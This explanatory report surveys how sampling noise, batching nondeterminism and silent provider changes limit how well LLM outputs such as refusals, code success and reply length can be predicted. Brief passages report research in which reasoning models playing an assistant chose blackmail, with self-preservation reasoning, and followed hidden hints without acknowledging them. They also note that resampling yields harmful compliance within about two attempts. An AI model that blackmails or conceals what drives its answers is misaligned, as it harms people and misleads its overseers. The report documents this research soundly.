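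Commitment can also build up slowly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Each question came with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and they collected 40 chains in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

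In another experiment, four reasoning models played an assistant that could blackmail someone. Macar and colleagues took reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and resampled them 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, provided the researchers kept resampling until the plan did not reappear later in the chain.

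Forks do not lower the ceiling for a predictor that has only the prompt. The chance of refusal before a token is drawn is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by each token's probability. The prompt's refusal probability therefore already includes the uncertainty that later forks resolve.

The probability of the last token is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling. In the actress example, Bigelow and Holtzman's team put the model's confidence at nearly 100% at the last token but only about 40% at the first, when a different answer was most likely. A researcher who used the final figure would wrongly conclude that the outcome was almost perfectly predictable from the prompt.

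### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured sampling noise in refusals directly. The study sent 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, without a system prompt, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

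The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label. The first four columns each compare the five replies at one temperature, and the last compares all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
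| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Higher temperatures generally made the labels less stable, although Qwen 3's stability hardly changed above 0.3. Some labels changed even at a temperature of zero, partly because the replies were not always identical. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests the replies may have become too incoherent to help with the request. Another possible explanation is that refusals were spread over several openings, as in the "Sure" example above, so a higher temperature favoured them.

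These flip rates overstate how unpredictable the models are, because a single unusual reply is enough to count as a flip. If each reply to a request has a 2% chance of getting a label other than the usual one, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 20 replies will get a different label. A predictor that always guesses the usual label would still be right 98% of the time.

### What the stability index says about the ceiling

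Larsen's other measure, the Safety Stability Index, is much closer to a noise ceiling. A request's index is the share of its replies that have the most common label. If 15 of 20 replies are refusals, the index is 0.75. The average index over all requests is the simple majority-share estimate of the accuracy ceiling for a predictor that guesses one of three labels from the request alone. Larsen presents the index as a measure of safety and does not discuss predictors.

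| Model | Average index, as an accuracy ceiling | Accuracy of always guessing "refused" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.5% | 78.5% | 18.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 79.3% | 15.1 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 93.8% | 92.5% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.8% | 81.3% | 12.5 points |

The two Qwen models have the same estimated ceiling, and 93% accuracy would be close to the best possible score for either. But a predictor can gain far less from reading the requests on Qwen 3, because that model refuses almost everything in the set. Always guessing that Qwen 3 will refuse would score only slightly below 93%.

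The averages in the table pool all four temperatures, so they apply to a predictor that is not given the temperature. When each temperature is measured separately, the index for Llama 3.1 8B falls from 0.985 at temperature 0 to 0.926 at temperature 1, while the index for Gemma falls less, from 0.986 to 0.964.

All of these figures are probably too high, and the error can be substantial, because they are majority shares from only five or 20 replies. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, 23.6% of requests changed label, and an index of 0.926 means that the most common label covered, on average, about 69% of the five replies to those requests. We would expect about 69% if the true split were 70–30 and 67% if it were 50–50, and five replies are too few to distinguish the two. If all the unstable requests were 70–30, the true ceiling would be about 91%, and if they were all 50–50, it would be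 about 87%.

Larsen also reports how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B has the same label as the majority of all its replies. This is the same measure as the stability index, but the labels came from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, so it gives a second estimate of the ceiling. The pooled figure is 92.5%, compared with 94.4% under the Claude judge. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 90.3% and 92.6%. The choice of judge changes the estimated ceiling by about two points.

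### Noise from the judge

Some of the measured instability comes from the judge, not the subject model. Larsen checked this using requests whose five replies at temperature zero were identical to the last character, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The Claude judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero were therefore judge noise, and there could be more, because the check works only where all five replies match. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the noise. Larsen could not run the check for Gemma or Qwen 3.

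The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% and the average index rose from 0.941 to 0.965. The judge did not necessarily cause the whole difference, because removing the borderline replies that judges disagree about also removes real variation in the model's behaviour.

A predictor trained and tested on the judge's labels cannot predict the judge's random errors or the model's random draws, so both lower its ceiling. A better judge would reduce the noise from judging errors but not the noise from sampling.

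The flip rate and the index also depend on how the labels are defined. Merging partial compliance with full compliance cuts the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9% to 17.8% and raises the average index from 0.946 to 0.968. Merging partial compliance with refusal cuts the flip rate to 11.4% and raises the index to 0.976. But the second definition makes accuracy almost useless as a score for Qwen 3, which fully complied in only about 1% of its replies, because always guessing that it did not fully comply would be right about 99% of the time.

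### Which requests are unstable

Most requests had little or no sampling noise. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests received the same label all 20 times. Only 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs produced any fully compliant replies. But among those 454, the median number of attempts needed to get one was two, which helps an attacker who can ask again.

Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found that the instability was heavily concentrated in the 112 of 876 requests that asked for copyrighted text. Their average index was 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable, which Larsen defines as an index below 0.8. Hacking requests averaged 0.862, and 22% were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

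The exact category figures may be unreliable. Larsen does not say which model or judge they come from, and together with the figure for misinformation they imply about 132 unstable requests, more than the total reported for any single model. But the gap between copyright and the other categories is so large that a modest error would not change the conclusion.

Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This partly follows from how stability is measured. When a model always refuses most requests, any request it sometimes complies with must have a lower stability index, unless the model complies nearly always.

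Larsen trained a logistic regression to predict which requests would be unstable from eight surface features, including word count, average word length, number of sentences and number of sensitive words such as "bomb". It reached an AUROC of 0.73. Requests with obviously harmful words tended to be more stable, and those with several sentences less so. This AUROC does not measure how well the same features would predict a refusal. The regression predicts which requests will have a low ceiling for a refusal predictor, and it may do so partly by recognising copyright requests. Larsen describes the analysis as exploratory.

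The ceilings in this study apply to openly harmful requests and small models. A set with more borderline requests would have a lower ceiling, and larger models might be either more or less stable.

### Creative tasks

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured sampling noise in numeric outcomes. They asked 12 models to list creative uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 replies from each model to each wording at the provider's default settings. An automated system scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5. The two outcomes were the number of ideas in a reply and their average originality.

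They divided the total variance of each outcome into four parts. The interaction row covers wordings that affect some models more than others.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model replied | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and wording | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated replies to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

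The last row counts differences between models as predictable variance, so it does not give the ceiling for predicting a single subject model. With those differences removed, variation among repeated replies accounts for 18% (10.6 / 59.1) of the remaining variance in originality and 69% (33.7 / 48.7) of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. The R-squared ceilings for a predictor that has the prompt would then be 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas.

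Even these figures describe few of the models well. Haase and colleagues publish the average and standard deviation for every model and wording, so the same share can be calculated for each model. For originality, the share ranges from 6% for Gemma 3 27B to 61% for Mistral Nemo, with a median of about 25%. For the number of ideas, it ranges from 22% for GPT 5.2 to 98% for the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B, with a median of about 35%.

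The pooled share for the number of ideas is much higher than the median because three models account for more than 90% of the variance between repeated replies. GPT 5.1 listed 216 ideas on average in response to the plain version of the question, with a standard deviation of 132, while Mistral Nemo listed 11, with a standard deviation of 1.5. For a typical model, the number of ideas is only somewhat noisier than their originality.

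All ten prompts ask for the same thing, and four are minor variations on the plain version, such as one with spelling mistakes. More varied tasks would probably produce larger differences between prompts and so a higher ceiling. Originality is averaged over all the ideas in a reply, which smooths out much of the randomness, so the originality of a single idea would be harder to predict.

### Repeated runs on code

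Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, also report a "ceiling", but it is a different quantity from a noise ceiling. They wanted to know how much more precise a model's benchmark score becomes if researchers run each problem many times. Repetition averages out the randomness of the replies but not the data noise from a limited sample of problems. Their variance ceiling is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of the score:

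variance ceiling = 1 + E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)

Here p is the model's chance of solving a given problem. The R-squared ceiling for predicting a single run from the problem is exactly one divided by the ceiling Zhou and colleagues define, so it falls as theirs rises. They also report the R-squared figure, which they call the intraclass correlation.

In one study, researchers gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. They set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it. They used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each program was correct. After setting aside two models with inconsistent settings, they found a median variance ceiling of 1.34 with the more detailed prompt, equivalent to an R-squared ceiling of 0.74. The R-squared ceilings for individual models ranged from 0.59 for Gemini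 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. With the shorter prompt, the median was similar, at 0.77.

The ceilings are fairly high because few problems were borderline. On average, a model's five attempts at a problem all succeeded or all failed 79.7% of the time.

Their data also give a ceiling on prediction accuracy. For a yes-or-no outcome, the lowest possible error rate is between E[p(1 − p)] and twice that amount. For GPT-4.1, E[p(1 − p)] is 0.055, so the accuracy ceiling is between 89% and 95%. Always guessing "solved" would be right about 60% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the value is similar, 0.064, and the accuracy ceiling is between 87% and 94%. But its R-squared ceiling is much lower than GPT-4.1's, 0.59 against 0.78, mainly because Gemini 3 Flash solves 81% of the problems, which leaves less variation between problems for a predictor to explain.

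These ceilings are higher than the 0.5 implied by the curve that Wang fitted to other benchmarks. The low temperature is one likely reason, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not hold at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 common in tests of code generation. Some of the noise they measured came from the testing site, since 7.3% of runs timed out and identical programs can take different amounts of time. Without the testing site's noise, the ceilings would be slightly higher.

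A few runs are enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling on a new set of problems. Zhou and colleagues estimated the R-squared ceiling from two runs on half of the problems and checked it against the other half, and the average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs only reduced the error to 0.08, so most of it came from the small number of problems.

### Comparing the outcomes

The R-squared ceiling allows a rough comparison of these outcomes. Larsen does not report one, but the index for two labels (0.968) and the four refusal rates imply a ceiling between about 0.75 and 0.9 for full refusals. The other figures are medians across models, with the range in brackets.

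| Outcome | R-squared ceiling for a predictor that has the prompt |
|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | about 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Solving a programming problem | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Originality of ideas | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.94) |
| Number of ideas | 0.65 (0.02 to 0.78) |

The differences between models are larger than the differences between outcomes, and each row depends on the prompts the researchers chose. For the two yes-or-no outcomes, the noise comes mostly from a minority of borderline prompts, and a predictor could be almost perfect on the rest. The numerical outcomes have no similar majority of predictable prompts. In the creative task, every model's replies varied in originality and number of ideas on all ten prompts, although for some models the variation was very small.

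## Why replies differ even at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same full input should always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Larsen's four open models gave mixed labels to 5% to 12% of harmful requests at this setting. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at zero. Much of this variation starts with rounding errors.

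### How rounding changes a token

Models compute their token scores in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 gives the same result. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

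Every token score depends on many long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order shifts the scores slightly. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues against a common explanation for why the order would vary in language models, which is that a graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and add their parts in the order they finish. Some chip programs do add numbers this way, but the calculation that produces a model's scores normally uses none of them. In the company's example, one large matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives the same result to the last bit every time.

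The order varies because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size affects how the software divides up the sums. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same replies, but a user can't control how many other people are using it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rounding depends only on the shape of the batch, not on what the other users write.

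Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The best possible guess would therefore have been right 7.8% of the time for the full text but 99.2% of the time for the 103rd token.

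### Why so few flips change so much text

Rounding can change a token only when the top two scores are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's top tokens when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05.

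The number format also matters. Another run produced no changes with 32-bit numbers, 45 with the 16-bit format float16, and 320 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. At some input lengths, batch size had no effect. With 512-token inputs, for example, it didn't change the gap between the top two scores, so a researcher who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

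Larger models show similar rates. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models, counting only tokens whose preceding text was identical. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%, or about one token in 200, so most replies of several hundred tokens would contain at least one change.

Once two replies differ by one token, they usually stay different, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for more than a few tokens at a time.

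### When the answer changes, and not just the wording

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have been deterministic. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task. Some models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, according to the summary in *PromptResponse* (2026). Atil, Aykent and colleagues also proposed separate measures for agreement between whole texts and between the answers extracted from them.

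*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied caching in a more controlled comparison. When a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse the stored calculations for that text. This can change the order in which numbers are added, even on a server that handles one request at a time. The study tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without reuse. It also varied quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

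| Bits per weight | Problems | Text differed | Correctness differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | 3.5% | 0 problems |
| 8 | 200 | 44.5% | 4 problems (2.0%) |
| 4 | 500 | 45.4% | 12 problems (2.4%) |
| 3 | 200 | 48.0% | 3 problems (1.5%) |

Some answers became correct and others became incorrect, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. If half of all requests to the 4-bit model reused stored calculations, and a predictor had no information about which ones, its accuracy ceiling would be 77.3% for the exact text but 98.8% for whether the answer is correct. The R-squared ceiling for correctness would be about 0.93, well above most of the ceilings in the previous section.

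Long tasks are less stable. In the same study, the model used software tools in tasks that took about ten requests each. Reusing stored calculations changed what the model did in 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83% with 4-bit weights. The model completed too few of these tasks to show how this affected its success rate.

The long replies of reasoning models are also less stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy was as high as 9% with bfloat16 numbers, but almost zero with 32-bit numbers.

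Other tasks are much more stable. In the data-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the exact text varied in about 1% to 7% of cases, but a judge model rated the outputs equivalent more than 99% of the time. Judge models can also be unstable. When *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a judge model at temperature zero, 96.7% of its outcome labels stayed the same in one comparison and 93.3% in another.

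### Missing information that looks like noise

These differences are repeatable under the same conditions. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the model's replies were identical every time the server started from the same cache state. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty similarly describe the effect of batching as a small set of possible calculations, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. A predictor given the batch sizes and the state of the cache could therefore, in principle, account for the variation. People outside the company that runs the server don't have this information, so the variation is noise in their predictions.

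On an idle server, the batch size can stay the same and every repetition after the first can reuse stored calculations, so conditions may hardly vary. Resampling there can therefore overestimate the ceiling, as it does when a service returns saved replies.

### Making the server deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant computation to fix the problem, adding the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, involves sums over the whole text. Software often splits these sums into equal parts, and the number of parts can change with the workload. The new version fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes to two other operations, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

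The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. The improved version therefore took 61.5% longer than the standard software, which is a 38% loss of throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly gives the loss of throughput as 61.5%. It puts the overhead of a later version, in the serving software SGLang, at about 34%. The fix can also slow down other users' requests. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and only one needed a deterministic reply, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

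Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce this cost:

- LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates text in the usual way, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference.
- MarginGate rechecks a token only when the top two scores are close. This made Llama 3.1 8B deterministic with checks on 19% of tokens, but a distilled reasoning model needed checks on about half.
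- *CoRun* (2026) controls the shapes of the batches instead of rewriting all the calculations, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant computation.

*Vosti* (2026) points out that batch-invariant calculations alone don't make replies deterministic, because replies can also depend on how the server splits long prompts and what it caches. Users can't install these fixes on a service that someone else runs, and *GYROval* reports that hosted services currently offer no guarantee of deterministic replies.

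### Changes that users can't see

A service can also change the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (each a particular model offered by a particular provider) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year across all those monitored. None were on the 19 endpoints from OpenAI. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

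Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used near-ties to detect changes to a model without access to its probabilities. They looked for very short prompts that produced different first words at temperature zero, and found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. Even a slight change to a model usually breaks such a tie, so the replies all start with the same word. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found lasting changes on eight.

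Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Anyone who missed the notice and kept requesting the old model by name would have received replies from the new one.

A provider might also switch to a quantised copy to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed statistical tests that could detect this, but the two monitoring studies could not tell whether quantisation caused the changes they found. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, rounding the Qwen model's weights to 4 bits, without changing the arithmetic, changed how it proceeded in 77 of 80 tool-use tasks. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), even switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts. The effect on accuracy can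 be much smaller. On the 200 mathematics problems, the Qwen model got 183 right with 16-bit weights and 180 with 4-bit weights.

Routing can vary from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, which included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. A dishonest reseller could also deliberately send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution". Suppose the advertised model always refuses a certain prompt, the cheaper one always answers it, and 10% of requests go to the cheaper one. Both models are deterministic, but the accuracy ceiling for that prompt is 90% without information about which model will reply.

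The model may not even run at the temperature the user requested. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting the temperature of its reasoning model has no effect. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also choose default system prompts and other settings, usually without documenting them.

### Deterministic replies can still be hard to predict

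If the model, the settings and the order of addition stay fixed, each full input has one reply at temperature zero. Every refusal probability is then 0 or 1, and the ceiling for a predictor with the full input is 100%. Without batch-invariant computation, the ceiling is slightly lower, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

Temperature zero may not raise the ceiling for surface features at all. If each group's refusal rate in the earlier example of safe, borderline and dangerous prompts stays the same at temperature zero, the model always refuses half of the borderline prompts and always answers the other half, instead of refusing each one half the time. A predictor whose features can't separate safe prompts from borderline ones still treats them as one large group with a refusal rate of 12.7%, so its ceilings don't change.

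| Information | Accuracy with sampling | Accuracy at zero | R-squared with sampling | R-squared at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features that merge safe and borderline prompts | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Full prompt, here also the full input | 88.1% | 100% | 0.59 | 1 |

The total variance in refusals is also the same, but the variation between replies to the same prompt has become variation between prompts. *GYROval* quotes Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may simply move variance in this way. A predictor benefits from this only if it can work out which borderline prompts the model refuses.

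## Reply length, a case where the limit has been measured

Longer replies use more memory and computing time, so companies that run language models would like to know a reply's length in advance. According to *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), without knowing the length, many servers set aside enough memory for the longest reply allowed, which limits how many requests they can handle at once. Most also serve requests in order of arrival, so one very long reply can hold up a queue of short ones.

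Length is also a convenient outcome for studying noise ceilings. A program can count tokens exactly, so no judge adds labelling errors like those in Larsen's refusal study. Resampling takes little compute, and because length is a number instead of a yes or no, even a few replies to a prompt show how much reply length varies.

### The noise radius

Wang and colleagues collected 16 replies to each prompt from two subject models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, at a temperature of 0.8. The prompts were school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, tasks based on long texts, and real chat messages. For each prompt, they found the median length of the 16 replies and then the average distance of the replies from that median:

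noise radius = (1/16) × Σ |length of reply − median length|

They then tested several predictors on new prompts. The table shows the average error in tokens across the four types of task.

| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median length in the training data | 131.8 | 94.7 |
| S³, a small separate language model that reads the prompt | 89.2 | 64.5 |
| TRAIL, an earlier probe of the subject model's hidden states | 64.2 | 49.1 |
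| ProD-D, the best new probe | 56.8 | 44.3 |
| Noise radius, for comparison | 42.8 | 37.4 |

The best probe's error appears to be close to the limit, and on some tasks below it. On long texts, its error for Llama was 37.7 tokens, below the noise radius of 56.4.

This is possible because the errors in the table are distances from the median of 16 replies, not from the length of any one reply. A predictor that always gave the prompt's true median would still have some error, because the median of 16 replies is itself an estimate. If the lengths followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), that error would be about 30% of the noise radius, or 13 tokens for Qwen. Errors on this test can therefore fall well below the noise radius, although Wang and colleagues treat an error near it as a sign that most of what remains is randomness.

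The noise radius is close to a true limit for a server operator who needs to predict the length of one new reply. On average, no guess made from the prompt can be closer to the new reply's length than the true median is. The measured radius is slightly below this limit because the median of 16 replies fits those replies better than the true median does.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of their probe on one reply per prompt and scored it both ways. This makes it possible to check how the predictor's own error and the noise combine. They do not simply add up, because they often cancel. A guess that is 30 tokens above the median is exactly right when the reply happens to be 30 tokens longer than usual. For independent errors, the squares add, as with the sides of a right-angled triangle:

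error against one reply ≈ √(error against the median² + noise radius²)

This rule is exact for root-mean-square errors and only approximate for average absolute errors, but it matches all eight results to within 4%.

| Model and task | Noise radius | Error against the median | Error against one reply, from the rule | Error against one reply, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 32.9 | 33.6 | 47.0 | 47.1 |
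| Qwen, programming | 25.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen, long texts | 57.2 | 65.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen, chat | 56.1 | 130.6 | 142.1 | 147.2 |
| Llama, mathematics | 20.4 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama, programming | 27.1 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama, long texts | 56.4 | 43.5 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama, chat | 45.7 | 99.0 | 109.0 | 109.7 |

On long texts, the Llama probe's error is below the noise radius when measured against the median length and well above it when measured against the length of one reply. The same rule suggests that ProD-D's predictions would be off by about 72 tokens for a single Qwen reply and 60 for a single Llama reply, roughly 60% to 70% above the noise radius. Most of the excess comes from chat messages.

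### Why the median is the best guess

Suppose a predictor raises its guess by one token. Its absolute error falls by one for every reply longer than the old guess and rises by one for every other reply. Raising the guess therefore helps until at least half of the replies are at or below it, so the best guess is the median. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean.

The difference between the median and the mean matters when a few replies are very long. If five replies have lengths of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 900 tokens, the median is 120 and the mean is 272. Guessing 120 for every reply gives an average error of 164 tokens, and guessing 272 gives 251.

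Most earlier predictors learned from one sampled reply per prompt. For the prompt in this example, the training label would be 900 one time in five, and that label alone would not show that 900 was unusual. This noise averages out over a large enough training set, but it slows learning.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. ProD-M uses the median length of the 16 replies as the label. ProD-D sorts the 16 lengths into bins and trains the probe to predict the share of replies in each bin, which captures the spread of the lengths as well as their centre. When a single number is needed, ProD-D uses the median of the predicted distribution.

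The benefit is real but smaller than one of the paper's comparisons suggests. ProD-M's reported average error for Qwen rises from 60.7 to 80.9 tokens when single replies replace medians, but this comparison also changes the test from predicting a median to predicting one reply. When both versions predict the median, the error is 60.7 tokens with median labels and 66.2 with single replies, so median labels reduce it by 8%. For Llama, they reduce it by 5%. ProD-D improves on the single-reply version by 14% for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

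These gains required 16 times as many training replies. Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer test that fixed the total number of replies, so more replies per prompt meant fewer prompts. On long texts, ProD-D trained on three replies to each of about 1,263 prompts had an error of 57.8 tokens for Qwen, compared with 65.4 for the probe trained on one reply to each of 3,789 prompts. On chat messages, the best results were only about 2% better than with one reply per prompt, and on mathematics problems one reply per prompt worked best.

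### A limit calculated from 200 replies per prompt

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, calculated the limit for single replies directly. They took 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled 200 replies to each from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.6. They needed 200 replies per prompt to estimate each prompt's standard deviation, σ, to within about 10%.

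For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest possible average error is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The average σ was 162 tokens, which gives a minimum error of 129.5 tokens. The best of ten predictors, a simple neural network that used hidden states from every layer, had an error of 168.1 tokens. Even an ideal predictor would come within 100 tokens of the actual length only 57.9% of the time, and the best real one did so 48.9% of the time.

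Nine of the ten predictors had errors between 168 and 193 tokens, despite very different designs. Shi and colleagues conclude that randomness causes most of the error. Their inequality states that the total error is at most the minimum error plus the predictor's average distance from the true mean. That distance is therefore at least 38.6 tokens, the total error minus the minimum, but they describe this figure as the most that the predictor's own mistakes could amount to. The triangle rule gives a distance of about 107 tokens. So a predictor can be within 30% of the minimum error while its guesses are far from the true average lengths.

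The minimum error also differs greatly between subject models. The average σ was 112 tokens for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 261 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gives minimum errors of about 89 and 208. An error of 150 tokens would be mediocre for the Llama model but impossibly low for the Qwen model. Shi and colleagues therefore object to the benchmark in Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, which compares methods across different combinations of model and data. Shi and colleagues' own version of Xie and colleagues' method had an error of 467 tokens and was the only outlier among the ten.

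### How long the tails are

In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 replies from Llama 3 8B to each of 1,000 chat prompts. They found that the lengths of replies to the same prompt were very heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a normal distribution. On average, the 90th percentile of a prompt's reply lengths was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th was 10.8 times the median. These ratios were lowest for code and highest for conversation and role play.

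| Type of prompt | 90th percentile / median | 99th percentile / median |
|---|---|---|
| Code and structured output | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Translation and reformulation | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Factual questions | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Creative writing | 5.6 | 13.0 |
| Conversation and role play | 7.5 | 16.5 |

These averages may partly reflect prompts that usually get a very short reply, since an occasional paragraph is many times longer than a one-word answer. But the standard deviation exceeded the mean for 78.6% of the prompts, so the wide spread was not limited to a few prompts.

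Shi and colleagues found much less variation. In their main experiment, the standard deviation of reply length was typically about 15% of the mean, and the lengths were close to normal with a slight skew towards long replies. For the Llama model, the standard deviation was about 20% of the mean. Wang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues', although both groups used Llama 3 8B and prompts from the same chat collection. Wang and colleagues found a typical noise radius of only 11% to 18% of the median length, depending on the model and task. They too describe the lengths as heavy-tailed, but in the six examples they highlight, the longest of 100 replies was only two to four times the median.

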